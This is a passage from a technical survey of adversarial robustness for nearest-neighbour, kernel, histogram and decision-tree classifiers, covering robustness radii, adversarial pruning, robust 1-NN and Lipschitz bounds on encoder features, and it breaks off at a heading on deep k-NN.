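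Real networks do much worse than this bound guarantees. In experiments reported in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), label noise made networks more vulnerable on the full MNIST training set. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to the way particular models fit noise. They also found that randomly flipped labels did more harm than human labelling mistakes at the same rate. According to *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), fitting noise can severely worsen performance under attack without harming ordinary accuracy, even when the true rule is robust.

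### Letting k grow

The collapse doesn't happen if k grows fast enough with n. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that with k of order √(dn log n), where d is the number of features, the regions where k-NN is robust approach those of the Bayes optimal classifier. The vote has to be right everywhere within r, because an attacker can search that whole area for an error. With k this large, the share of 1s among the k examples in every ball is close to its expected value.

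This k is too large to be practical. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, √(dn log n) is about 22,700 before any constant factor. That is more than a third of the training set and nearly four times the number of images of each digit, which is about 6,000. With 784 features, the training set would need about 150 million examples for the formula to give a k below 1% of its size.

Ordinary accuracy converges to the best possible for any k that tends to infinity more slowly than n. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left open whether robustness needs k to grow so much faster. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) largely answered this question in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. They show that, for a fixed number of features, k only has to grow faster than log n and more slowly than n. They also prove that k of order log n is too small for some distributions.

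A calculation in one dimension shows where log n comes from. The chance that at least half of k votes are wrong is at most (4η(1 − η))^(k/2). On a line, the k nearest neighbours are always consecutive, so n examples form about n possible sets of neighbours. To expect less than one wrong set among 60,000, this bound requires:

| η | k | k divided by log n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 127 | 11 |
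| 0.6 | 540 | 49 |
| 0.55 | 2,190 | 199 |

The last column doesn't depend on n. If k is a fixed multiple of log n, the votes are reliable only where η is far enough from ½, and a strip on either side of the Bayes boundary remains fragile however large n gets. If k grows faster than log n, for instance as (log n)², this strip shrinks to nothing.

This result depends implicitly on the number of features, d. The number of neighbour sets can grow like a power of n that increases with d, so the same calculation multiplies k by roughly d. The 2021 theorem therefore doesn't show that a small k is safe for MNIST.

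Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also measure robustness differently, giving each input x its own region instead of using one radius r for all inputs. The region contains the points closer to x than to any place where the other label is at least as likely. It includes everything within half the distance from x to the nearest such place, so inputs farther from these places get larger regions. The ideal classifier for these regions agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier wherever data occur, and gives every other point the label of the nearest place where data occur. It is as accurate as the Bayes optimal classifier, and no equally accurate classifier can be robust on larger regions around every input.

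### Distribution, sample and algorithm

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri separate three reasons why a trained classifier may be fragile, by analogy with the standard analysis of ordinary error. Distributional robustness is the share of inputs that have a radius of at least r as the size of the training set goes to infinity. Finite-sample robustness is the share with n training examples, which may be lower because n is too small. Algorithmic robustness covers differences between training methods given the same data.

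The categories overlap because the limit in the first one depends on the training method. In the region with η = 0.9, 1-NN has no distributional robustness, but the Bayes optimal classifier for the same distribution is very robust there. Attributing 1-NN's lack of robustness to the distribution would therefore be misleading, since a method with a growing k would do well on it.

### Separated classes

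The effect of the algorithm is easiest to see when the classes are well separated. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, assume that the two classes are more than 2r apart, so each input's label is certain and some classifier has perfect astuteness at r. They ask which local methods approach perfect astuteness as n grows, at a radius slightly smaller than r.

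They study methods in which each training point xᵢ votes with a weight wᵢ(x') that depends on the input x', with the weights adding up to 1. In k-NN, the k nearest points have weight 1/k each and the rest have none. Their condition is that, for a random input X and any distances a < b,

E[ sup over x' within a of X of ( total weight of training points farther than b from x' ) ] → 0

The classical condition for accuracy, from Stone's theorem (1977), concerns only the weights at X. Robustness requires distant points to lose their influence at every place the attacker can reach. To see why this is enough, suppose the attacker moves X to x', a little less than r away. The other class is more than 2r from X, so it is more than r from x', and every training point within r of x' has the right label. If these points have nearly all the weight, the attack fails.

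k-NN meets the condition whenever k/n tends to zero, even with k = 1. The ball of radius b − a around X contains some fixed share of the data, so it eventually holds more than k training points. All of them are within b of x', and none of the k nearest neighbours can be farther away than that.

Kernel classifiers give every training point a weight that falls with its distance divided by a bandwidth h. The border between two classes approaches the midpoint if h tends to zero and the weight falls faster than any power of the distance. Suppose class A sits at −1 on a line and has 10% of the data, while class B sits at 1 and has the other 90%. With Gaussian weights e^(−(t/h)²) at distance t, the border is at about −0.55h², which moves to the midpoint 0 as h shrinks. With weights 1/(1 + (t/h)²), the border tends to −0.5. That point is three times as close to A as to B, so each A point gets about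 nine times the weight of a B point, which balances B having nine times as many points. The second classifier labels all the data correctly, but its radius at A stays near 0.5 when it could be 1.

(The paper's own counterexample uses a kernel that stops falling beyond a certain distance. That kernel already mislabels the smaller class without any attack, so it doesn't show accuracy and robustness coming apart.)

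Histogram classifiers can remain vulnerable to small perturbations even when they converge to the best possible accuracy. They divide space into cubic cells, split any cell with too many training points, and label each cell by majority vote, with a default label for empty cells. Suppose class 1 fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 and class 0 fills the interval from 0.5 to 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives data, so if the default label is 0, the border stays at the edge of class 1. At r = 0.1, every class 1 input above 0.15 is vulnerable, which is 20% of all inputs if the classes are equally common. 1-NN would put the border near 0.375.

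Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri used exact attacks to test 1-NN and histogram classifiers on two interleaved half-moons without noise. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, astuteness approached 1 for 1-NN as the training set grew, but 0.5 for the histogram. A classifier can therefore remain vulnerable to adversarial examples as training data grow, even when the classes are cleanly separated.

### Dimension

The number of examples 1-NN needs on separated classes depends on the shape of the data. Images have hundreds of pixels, but the plausible ones may vary in far fewer ways. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as a smooth surface of dimension m in a space of dimension d, and call d − m the codimension. Suppose the surfaces are 2R apart. A point within r of one surface is then at least 2R − r from the other. If every point of each surface has a training example of its class within distance s, then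 a point within r of a surface is at most r + s from an example of that surface's class. So 1-NN correctly classifies every point within r of the surfaces, apart from ties, if s is at most 2(R − r).

The number of examples needed to get this close to every point of a surface grows exponentially with m but doesn't depend on d, so extra pixels that add no real variation don't increase the number of examples 1-NN needs.

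They compare 1-NN with a simplified model of adversarial training, a learner that guarantees the right label only within distance R of each training example. For two flat surfaces at distance 2, with R = 1 and r = 0.5, 1-NN can use examples about 1.63 times as far apart as the other learner needs. In 20 dimensions, 1-NN therefore needs about 18,000 times fewer examples.

High codimension makes balls around the examples inefficient at covering the space near the data surface. If 100 examples lie on a grid over a 10 × 10 square, one unit apart, balls of radius 1 around them cover the whole square. But if the square lies in a 784-dimensional space, the balls fill at most 0.8% of the volume within distance 1 of it. The Voronoi cells leave no gaps, because they extend away from the surface in all the extra directions. A point above the square has the same nearest example as the point on the square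 directly below it.

A real network doesn't necessarily behave badly outside the balls, so the model may underestimate how well adversarial training works. Still, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves a related result for ordinarily trained two-layer ReLU networks. The gap between the ambient dimension and the data's intrinsic dimension doesn't affect accuracy on normal data, but it makes the networks easier to attack in directions that lead away from the data.

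The intrinsic dimension of the data, m in this model, does matter for nearest neighbours. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that the expected change needed to make an input's k-th nearest neighbour its nearest shrinks as the local intrinsic dimension rises. This dimension is ℓ if the number of neighbours within distance t grows like t^ℓ. The nearest neighbour is then typically k^(−1/ℓ) times as far away as the k-th, so the attacker has to cover about 1 − k^(−1/ℓ) of the distance to the k-th neighbour. For the hundredth neighbour, this share is 90% when ℓ = 2, 37% when ℓ = 10 and 4.5% when ℓ = 100. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (2020) adds that the share varies less from case to case as ℓ grows.

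These figures are fractions of a distance that may itself be larger in high dimensions. They also describe a change in the order of the neighbours, which changes the label only if the new nearest neighbour belongs to another class.

### The part that more data cannot remove

When classes touch, some excess error under attack remains no matter how much training data is added. Zhang and colleagues worked out how large this error is in the worst case. As noted in the first section, a classifier's excess error under attack (its adversarial excess risk) equals, up to a factor of two, its ordinary excess error plus the share of inputs within r of a label change (its boundary susceptibility).

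The proof treats each input x separately. If the classifier gives a single label to everything within r of x, the attacker cannot change the label, and only ordinary error counts. If both labels occur within r, the attacker can always cause an error. The Bayes optimal classifier errs with probability ½ − |η(x) − ½|, so the excess in this second case is ½ + |η(x) − ½|, which is between ½ and 1. Adding up the excess over all inputs gives the result. In the region with η = 0.9, 1-NN with plenty of data has an ordinary excess error of 0.08, but its adversarial excess risk approaches 0.9.

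A classifier can lower its susceptibility by ignoring small features of the true boundary. Suppose η dips below ½ on a strip of width h, inside a region where it is otherwise above ½. Let η have smoothness 1, meaning that it changes at a limited rate, so the dip is at most about h deep. The classifier has two options:

- It can erase the strip and output 1 throughout. It then makes extra errors at a rate of about h on a share h of the inputs, which costs about h².
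- It can keep the strip. Inputs within r of its edges are then vulnerable, which costs about r.

Erasing a strip carries a smaller penalty than keeping it when the strip is narrower than about √r. At r = 0.01, the penalty for keeping a strip of width 0.05 or 0.2 is 0.01, while the penalty for erasing it is 0.0025 at the smaller width and 0.04 at the larger.

The total damage depends on how many such strips there can be. The margin exponent α limits this number, because the share of inputs with η within t of ½ can be at most a constant times t^α. With α = 0.5, strips of width √r can cover a share of about (√r)^0.5 = r^0.25 of the inputs, so there can be about r^0.25/r^0.5 = r^(−0.25) strips. Each adds about r to the damage whichever option the classifier takes, so the total is of order r^0.75. Ignoring constants, this is 0.032 at r = 0.01 and 0.001 at r = 0.0001, so reducing the attacker's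 radius by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of only about 32.

For general smoothness β, the exponent is β(1 + α)/(β + 1) when αβ is below 1. When αβ is above 1, too little of the input space is ambiguous to hold many strips, and the added error is proportional to r. At αβ = 1, the added error is also of order r if β is at most 1, but has an extra logarithmic factor if β is larger. If η is smoother in some features than in others, the feature in which it is least smooth determines the added error.

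The second term is the classifier's loss from having to learn from n examples. With d equally smooth features, it is of order n^(−β(1 + α)/(2β + d)), and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the sum of the two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With β = 1, α = 0.5 and one feature, the second term is n^(−0.5). At r = 0.01, it equals the loss from the attack at about a thousand examples, and more data beyond that bring little improvement. With ten features, the second term is n^(−1/8), and the two losses are equal only at about 10¹² examples.

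The optimal method fits simple curves within small windows. For β = 1, the windows are at least about √r wide, which smooths away the strips that are not worth keeping but can reduce ordinary accuracy. With one feature and r = n^(−0.5), a classifier that learns as fast as possible without an attack has a worst-case adversarial excess risk of order n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−3/8) for the best classifier under attack. The conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness is mild, since the ratio of these two risks is only about 1.8 even at a million examples, ignoring constants.

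Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on 569 breast tumour cases described by three features. Its error averaged 6.4% over 17 attack sizes from 0 to 0.08. Two nearest-neighbour methods designed for robustness averaged 8.9% and 9.6%, and two adversarially trained networks averaged 6.8% and 7.0%.

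## Removing training points to enlarge the radius

A nearest-neighbour classifier has small robustness radii wherever differently labelled training points lie close together, because the border has to pass between them. With a larger k, other neighbours can outvote such points, but this requires a lot of data. Yang and colleagues instead propose adversarial pruning, which, for a chosen radius r, deletes the fewest training points needed to leave differently labelled points at least 2r apart. Any local classifier can then be trained on the remaining points.

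### Finding the fewest deletions

In an example with six training points on a line, class A is at 0, 2 and 6 and class B is at 3, 8 and 9. For r = 2, differently labelled points must be at least 4 apart. Five pairs are too close: (0, 3), (2, 3), (6, 3), (6, 8) and (6, 9).

If we draw a dot for each point and a line for each of these pairs, deleting a point removes all its lines. The task is then to find the smallest set of dots that touches every line, which is the vertex cover problem again. Here, deleting 3 and 6 is enough, but a single deletion is not, because the pairs 0–3 and 6–8 share no point.

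A matching is a set of pairs that share no points. With two classes, every line joins an A to a B, so by Kőnig's theorem the smallest cover has as many points as the largest matching. A search finds the cover from the matching {0–3, 6–8}. It starts at the A points outside the matching, here only 2, and goes from A to B along any line, but from B to A only along matched pairs. It goes from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 0, where it ends. The points to delete are the B points it reached (3) and the A points it did not reach (6).

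The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a largest matching in about m√n steps for n points and m close pairs. With three or more classes, three mutually close points can all have different labels. Two of them must then be deleted, although their largest matching is a single pair. Finding the fewest deletions is NP-hard when there are three or more classes.

A greedy method still works for any number of classes. It picks a pair that is too close, deletes both points, and repeats until no such pair is left. It deletes at most twice as many points as necessary, because any solution has to delete at least one point from each of these pairs. On the six points, it might delete 0 and 3, then 6 and 8. The remaining points are then far enough apart, though deleting two points would have been enough.

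With the best deletions, the 1-NN radii change as follows:

| Training point | Class | Radius before | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | deleted |
| 6 | A | 1 | deleted |
| 8 | B | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | B | 2 | 4 |

### What the deletions guarantee

After pruning, 1-NN has a radius of at least r at every remaining training point. Suppose an attacker moves a remaining point a, of class A, by less than r. Every remaining point of another class is at least 2r from a, so it is more than r from the moved input. Since a is less than r away, the nearest remaining point still belongs to A.

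This proof assumes that the classifier and the attacker use the same distance. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, pruning and attacks use ℓ∞, but 1-NN picks neighbours by Euclidean distance. Moving a across its bisector with b then takes an ℓ∞ change of ‖b − a‖₂² / (2‖b − a‖₁). In the worst case, a and b differ by 2r in one coordinate and by 2r/(√d + 1) in each of the others, and the guaranteed radius is only 2r/(√d + 1). With 25 features and r = 0.3, it is 0.1.

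The guarantee is weaker for test inputs. If the nearest remaining training point is at distance t, the same argument gives a radius of at least r − t, which is no guarantee once t reaches r. In the three-point example, pruning can shrink the radius at z. At r = 1.5, a₁ and b are too close, at only 2 apart, but a₂ and b are far enough apart, so deleting either a₁ or b is enough. If pruning deletes b, every input gets the label A and the radius at z is infinite. If it deletes a₁, the radius at z falls from 1.414 to 0.447, the distance from z to the border between a₂ and b. The guarantee doesn't cover z in this case because the nearest remaining point is 4 away.

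The guarantee doesn't extend to decision trees either. Suppose the only training points are an A at (0, 0) and a B at (0.1, 3). The tests x₁ ≤ 0.05 and x₂ ≤ 1.5 both separate them, so a standard tree may choose either. The first gives the A point a radius of 0.05 and the second gives it 1.5. Pruning at r = 1 deletes neither point, so it doesn't affect this choice.

### The most astute classifier

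Pruning has a second justification, which concerns the best classifier for a known distribution. For a classifier f, let Sⱼ be the set of inputs that f labels j with a radius of at least r. An input counts towards astuteness only if it lies in one of these sets and has the matching label, so

Ast(f, r) = Σⱼ ∫ over Sⱼ of Pr(y = j | x) dμ(x)

where μ is the distribution of inputs. These sets are always at least 2r apart, since the point halfway between two closer inputs would need two labels. Conversely, given any sets at least 2r apart, we can build a classifier that outputs j everywhere within r of Sⱼ, and each input in Sⱼ then has a radius of at least r. Maximising astuteness therefore means choosing sets at least 2r apart that make the sum as large as possible. Yang and colleagues call the resulting classifier r-optimal. At r = 0, it is the Bayes optimal classifier.

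For larger r, the r-optimal classifier can differ a lot from the Bayes optimal one. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and label 1 has probability 0.9 except on a strip of width 0.3 in the middle, where label 0 has probability 0.9. The Bayes optimal classifier is right 90% of the time. At r = 0.1, inputs within 0.1 of either edge of the strip are vulnerable, so its astuteness is only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. A classifier that always outputs 1 has an accuracy and an astuteness of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, and is r-optimal here. With these probabilities, the constant classifier has higher astuteness than the Bayes optimal one whenever the strip is narrower than 4.5r.

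Pruning solves the same problem using the training set in place of the distribution. It chooses sets of training points at least 2r apart and maximises the number of points in them. If the sample is representative, the chosen points should lie roughly where the optimal sets do. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved in 2020 that pruning followed by k-NN approaches the highest possible astuteness, at a radius slightly below r, as long as k/n tends to zero. This includes k = 1, whose radius would otherwise collapse on noisy data because of the scattered minority labels that pruning deletes. In their test on noisy half-moons, pruned 1-NN approached an astuteness of 0.8 at radius 0.09, while a pruned histogram classifier reached only 0.7.

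### Keeping the points with confident labels

An earlier defence, the robust 1-NN from *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, also deletes training points but first protects some from deletion. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri considered keeping the largest separated subset, but rejected this method because it is unstable even for large training sets. The tie between a₁ and b is a small example of this instability, since an arbitrary choice decides whether z's radius is 0.447 or infinite.

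Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each training point, look at the labels of its k nearest training points, where k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². If the share of 1s is within Δ of one half, the point gets no confident label. Otherwise its confident label is the majority label.
2. Protect a point if its own label equals its confident label and every training point within r has that same confident label.
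3. Keep all the protected points and as many others as possible, with differently labelled points more than r apart.

The final classifier is 1-NN on the points that remain. The confidence test is strict. With the experiments' settings (Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1) and 2,000 training points, it uses 157 neighbours and requires more than 95% of them to share a label. On a set of 500 shellfish measurements, it uses 136 neighbours, over a quarter of the data.

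Step 3 uses a distance of r, whereas Yang and colleagues use 2r. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri state that an input within τ of a protected point has a radius of at least r − 2τ, but their condition guarantees only half that, r/2 − τ. Two protected points of different classes can be just over r apart, which puts the border only about r/2 from each.

The two defences also aim at different classifiers. Robust 1-NN is meant to be robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is. In the strip example, it would therefore try to keep the strip and its 54% astuteness, while pruning would delete the strip and aim for 66%. Pruning is better against an attacker with a known budget of r, but Robust 1-NN loses less ordinary accuracy.

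### Dropping the single radius

Both methods use one r for all inputs, which works badly when some classes are much closer together than others. Suppose a third of inputs are spread over each of three intervals: class B from 0 to 1, class A from 1.2 to 2.2, and class B from 8 to 9. At r = 0.1, a classifier can give every input a radius of at least 0.1, but an r-optimal classifier may put the second border anywhere between 2.3 and 7.9, so inputs near 8 may have a radius of only 0.1. At r = 1, the first two intervals are too close together, so the best classifier fails on one of them, a third of all inputs.

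The ideal classifier from the last section, which Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proposed in 2021 and call neighbourhood optimal, avoids the choice. Outside the data, it assigns the label of the nearest place where data occur, so its borders in this example are at 1.1 and 5.1. It labels every input correctly, and the radius at 8 is 2.9. Ordinary k-NN approaches this classifier without any pruning if k grows at a suitable rate with the size of the training set.

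An experiment tested the idea using kernel classifiers on circles of different sizes, with 20% of labels flipped. With an exponentially falling kernel, astuteness on regions adapted to each input approached the best possible value of 80%. A kernel that fell only polynomially did worse as the regions grew. The experiment had only three trials of 20 inputs each.

Adapted regions shrink to nothing near a border, so high astuteness on them guarantees little against an attack of fixed radius. In the strip example, the neighbourhood optimal classifier keeps the strip and has an astuteness of only 54% at r = 0.1. This classifier is still the better target when we don't know how far the attacker can move a point, or when accuracy must not fall.

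### What pruning achieved in 2020

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on their nine two-class data sets, using r = 0.3 in ℓ∞ throughout. The table gives their defence scores for 1-NN. These are the ratios of mean radii introduced earlier, so a score above 1 is an improvement. The attack was exact. For adversarial training, they attacked every training point once and added the altered copies, with their original labels, to the training set.

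| Data set | Points kept by pruning | Accuracy before and after pruning | Score, adversarial training | Score, robust 1-NN | Score, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 93% | 80.5%, 82.0% | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| cancer | 98% | 95.0%, 95.0% | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| covtype | 71% | 72.5%, 68.5% | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| diabetes | 67% | 69.5%, 66.0% | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 or 6 | 61% | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 |
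| Fashion-MNIST, 3 or 5 | 87% | 100%, 98.0% | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| fourclass | 68% | 100%, 75.0% | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| halfmoon | 57% | 92.0%, 84.0% | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 86% | 97.5%, 96.5% | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 |

Pruning raised the mean radius on every data set, but some of the gains are less useful than they look. The largest gain, on diabetes, came with an accuracy of 66.0%, which a classifier can match by giving every test patient the same answer. Such a classifier has an infinite radius. On fourclass, pruning tripled the mean radius but caused errors on a quarter of the test examples.

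Robust 1-NN scored the same as pruning on four data sets and lower on the other five. The ties may be cases where no point passed the confidence test, since the algorithm then has no points to protect from removal and keeps the largest separated subset.

Adversarial training lowered the 1-NN radius on eight of the nine data sets. In the six-point example, the closest adversarial example is at 2.5 for both the A point at 2 and the B point at 3. Adding both puts an A and a B in the same place, where the data were already too crowded, which may explain the smaller radius. Yang and colleagues describe adversarial training as usually harmful. Their results support this for 1-NN and 3-NN, but for single trees and for random forests, it raised the score on six of the nine data sets.

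There are also defences specific to trees, such as Chen and colleagues' robust splitting. An attacker can push training points near a threshold to either side of it, so the training algorithm scores each split as if those points had moved in the most damaging way. In the earlier example with (0, 0) and (0.1, 3), the algorithm rejects the test x₁ ≤ 0.05 and chooses x₂ ≤ 1.5.

For single trees, pruning scored higher than robust splitting on six data sets. Robust splitting scored higher on the other three: 5.86 to 2.37 on australian, 3.03 to 2.06 on Fashion-MNIST 3 or 5, and 3.97 to 1.32 on MNIST 1 or 7. The classes in the two image tasks were already nearly separated, so at r = 0.1 pruning deletes only 3 of the 13,007 MNIST images and 1 of the 12,000 Fashion-MNIST images. Trees on such data are fragile because their thresholds are badly placed, and deleting points does little to fix that. On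 halfmoon, pruning scored higher, 2.58 to 1.98, but the tree's accuracy fell from 95% to 67%.

For forests, pruning was ahead on seven data sets. Those scores come from the approximate attack, so they are less reliable.

### Objections to pruning

Pruning can delete the cases that matter most. If a few patients with a rare illness have test results close to those of many healthy people, removing the patients' points separates the two groups with the fewest deletions. Protecting confident points doesn't help, because rare cases seldom have 150 neighbours that share their label.

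UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, a blog post about the method, presents the deleted points as a loss that robustness requires. This is partly right, since one point of every pair that is too close together must be deleted, but it need not be the rarer one. Pruning could give rare cases a larger weight and minimise the total weight of the deleted points. With two classes, this problem can still be solved efficiently.

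Pruning can delete a whole class. In the three-point example, this may happen at r = 1.5, where deleting b is one of two equally good choices. Once r exceeds √5 ≈ 2.24, b is too close to both A points, and deleting it is the best choice. On real data, pruning at r = 0.5 left 1-NN with a single label, or nearly so, on three of the nine data sets. Comparing the pruned classifier's accuracy with the share of the most common class would reveal this problem, and would also have exposed the diabetes result.

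The remaining difficulty is choosing r. The value 0.3 was a poor choice for halfmoon, where r = 0.1 gives a score of 2.60 and an accuracy of 91.5%. Raising r to 0.3 increases the score only to 2.78 and lowers the accuracy by another 7.5 points.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, choose the attack size automatically by training an undefended random forest and searching for the ℓ∞ change that lowers its accuracy by 10% in relative terms. On six data sets, the chosen sizes ranged from 0.06 for credit records to 0.00015 for payment fraud, so one value would not have suited all of them. The method measures how fragile a particular forest is and doesn't account for what an attacker can do. The chosen size also depends heavily on the forest. When they trained a new undefended forest on the fraud data, the same attack size cut its accuracy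 from 77% to 10%.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on trees mostly changes the training algorithm and keeps all the data. Gerlach and colleagues compared eight ways of training tree ensembles, and Groot, a faster method related to robust splitting, gave the best combination of robustness and training time. On the fraud data, a Groot forest trained in 2.5 seconds and was 77% accurate without an attack and 76% accurate under attack. A robust form of boosting reached 78% on both measures but took 47 minutes to train. On a set of census records, the undefended forest was about as robust as the defended ones.

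These figures need the same check as the pruning results. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can become robust by mostly predicting the largest class, and a classifier that always predicted that class would also have the same accuracy with and without an attack.

Adversarial training can also work for boosted trees. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, on cybersecurity data, adding altered copies equal to a quarter of the training set raised XGBoost's robustness index from 0.184 to 0.340 and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.001. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores, generated both the altered copies and the test examples, so a different attack might find a smaller improvement. Even under Square Attack, accuracy was 32% for changes of up to 0.167 and 7% for changes of up to 0.3.

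Another proposal is to switch trees after an attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies the many small trees that are almost as accurate as the best one. Adversarial examples made for the best tree often failed against trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's. Switching helps a defender who notices an attack, but it doesn't enlarge the radius of any tree. An attacker who learns which tree is now in use can make new adversarial examples for it.

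In the newest direct comparison for nearest neighbours, two methods that delete training points did worse than Zhang and colleagues' curve fitting. Pruned k-NN and the 2018 robust 1-NN both made more errors on the breast tumour data at every attack size, including zero. Unlike pruning, curve fitting uses all the training points in a window, so points near the border still contribute to the estimate. The comparison covered only one data set and used a pool of attacks instead of an exact attack.

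## Nearest neighbours on neural network features

The methods so far compare raw inputs. This works badly for photographs, because shifting an object slightly can change most of the pixels. People who search for similar images therefore usually use a neural network called an encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and compare those vectors instead. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, give the usual reason, which is that the relevant similarity typically lies in what an image means.

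Encoders make k-NN more accurate even on easy images. On MNIST, k-NN with k = 75 classified 94.6% of test digits correctly using pixels and 98.7% using features from a small convolutional network (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*). With a good encoder, one can also add a new class by storing a few labelled examples, without retraining.

### Two radii

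Let φ be the encoder and g the nearest-neighbour classifier on feature vectors, so the whole classifier is f(x) = g(φ(x)). The feature radius, ρ(g, φ(x)), is the distance from φ(x) to the nearest feature vectors that g labels differently. The input radius, ρ(f, x), is the robustness radius used so far. An attacker who submits images has to change the image, so the input radius is the relevant one.

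A Lipschitz constant L connects the two. Suppose that for every input x',

‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖x' − x‖

If x' has a different label from x, its feature vector must be at least the feature radius away from φ(x). So L‖x' − x‖ is at least the feature radius, and dividing by L gives

ρ(f, x) ≥ ρ(g, φ(x)) / L

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* proves this for prototype classifiers. The inequality only has to hold for pairs that include x, so each input x can have its own constant L. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses such a local constant to turn guarantees about an encoder's features into guarantees about its inputs.

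Suppose the points of the three-point example are feature vectors. The feature radius at z is then √2 ≈ 1.414. If L is 10, no change to the input shorter than 0.141 can alter the label.

A feature radius doesn't show how robust a classifier is to changes in the input unless we also know L, the Lipschitz constant of the feature map. Multiplying every feature by 1,000 makes both the feature radius and L 1,000 times larger and leaves every label the same. The lower bound on the robustness radius is the feature radius divided by L, so it doesn't change.

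Real encoders can inflate the feature radius in a similar way. Sitawarin and Wagner trained one of their seven MNIST encoders with an extra loss that pushes the classes apart in feature space. k-NN on its features was the most accurate of the seven, at 99.4%, but also the easiest to fool, with a mean ℓ2 change of 1.71. On average, this encoder could stretch a tiny change to a test image by a factor of 37.8. The factor was 26.2 for an ordinary network and only 1.5 for an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the image from its features. k-NN on the autoencoder's features needed a mean change of 3.07, though its accuracy was only 95.1%. (These factors aren't valid values of L, because the encoder may be steeper a short distance away from the image.)

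### Why the bound can be very loose

L measures how much the encoder stretches distances in the direction it stretches most, but the nearest decision boundary may lie in a different direction. Suppose an encoder multiplies the first input coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. L is 10, so the bound at z is 0.141 as before. But the closest feature vector labelled B, (1, 1), comes from the input (0.1, 1), so the true input radius is 1.005.

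The closest feature vector with another label may also not belong to any input, which is why Massena and colleagues call their own Lipschitz bounds pessimistic. Suppose each input is a single number t. As t increases from 0, the feature vector moves at unit speed from z straight to a₂ and then straight to b. As t decreases from 0, it moves up through a₁ and keeps going. L is 1, so the tip at (1, 1) gives a bound of 1.414. But no input maps to the tip, and the label first changes halfway between a₂ and b, at t = 4 + √5 ≈ 6.24.

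Finally, one rarely knows the smallest valid L. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), computing the constant for the whole input space is often infeasible, and computing it exactly near one input is NP-complete. The product of the layers' constants is an easy substitute, but it can be far too large. For example, if one layer multiplies the two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the layers cancel and L is 1, but the product of their constants is 100.

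Sitawarin and Wagner avoided the last problem by training an autoencoder whose encoder has L = 1. They ran 1-NN on each layer and used the triangle bound (half the gap in distances) as the certificate. The results on MNIST were:

| 1-NN runs on | Accuracy | Mean certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.83% | 0.957 |
| First layer | 97.01% | 0.858 |
| Second layer | 97.23% | 0.782 |
| Third layer | 97.45% | 0.430 |
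| Last encoder layer | 97.52% | 0.391 |

The encoder raised accuracy by less than a percentage point and cut the certificates by more than half. An encoder with L = 1 can't stretch distances but can still shrink them, and each layer brought examples of different classes closer together. On the first layer, an attack needed a mean change of 1.82, about twice the certificate. Part of the gap between the two comes from the triangle bound. Solving the 1-NN quadratic programs in feature space and dividing the result by L would give a certificate at least as large.

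### Why the exact method fails

For 1-NN on raw inputs, the conditions for moving z into the cell of bⱼ are linear in the change δ. With an encoder, where aᵢ and bⱼ are now feature vectors, they become

vᵢ · (φ(z + δ) − φ(z)) ≥ cᵢ

This is linear in the new feature vector but not in δ, because φ is nonlinear. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* gives this nonlinearity as the reason the region-based attack cannot handle such classifiers.

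Suppose the encoder replaces x₁ with its absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute. The cell of b in feature space is still one wedge, but the inputs that map to it form two wedges, with tips at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The point halfway between the tips, (0, 1), is in neither wedge, so the set of inputs isn't convex and one quadratic program can't search it.

With a ReLU encoder, one could solve a separate program for every stored example and every pattern of active units, but there are usually far too many patterns. Solving the problem in feature space alone doesn't help the attacker either, because the solution may be a feature vector that no image produces.

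### Deep k-NN as a defence

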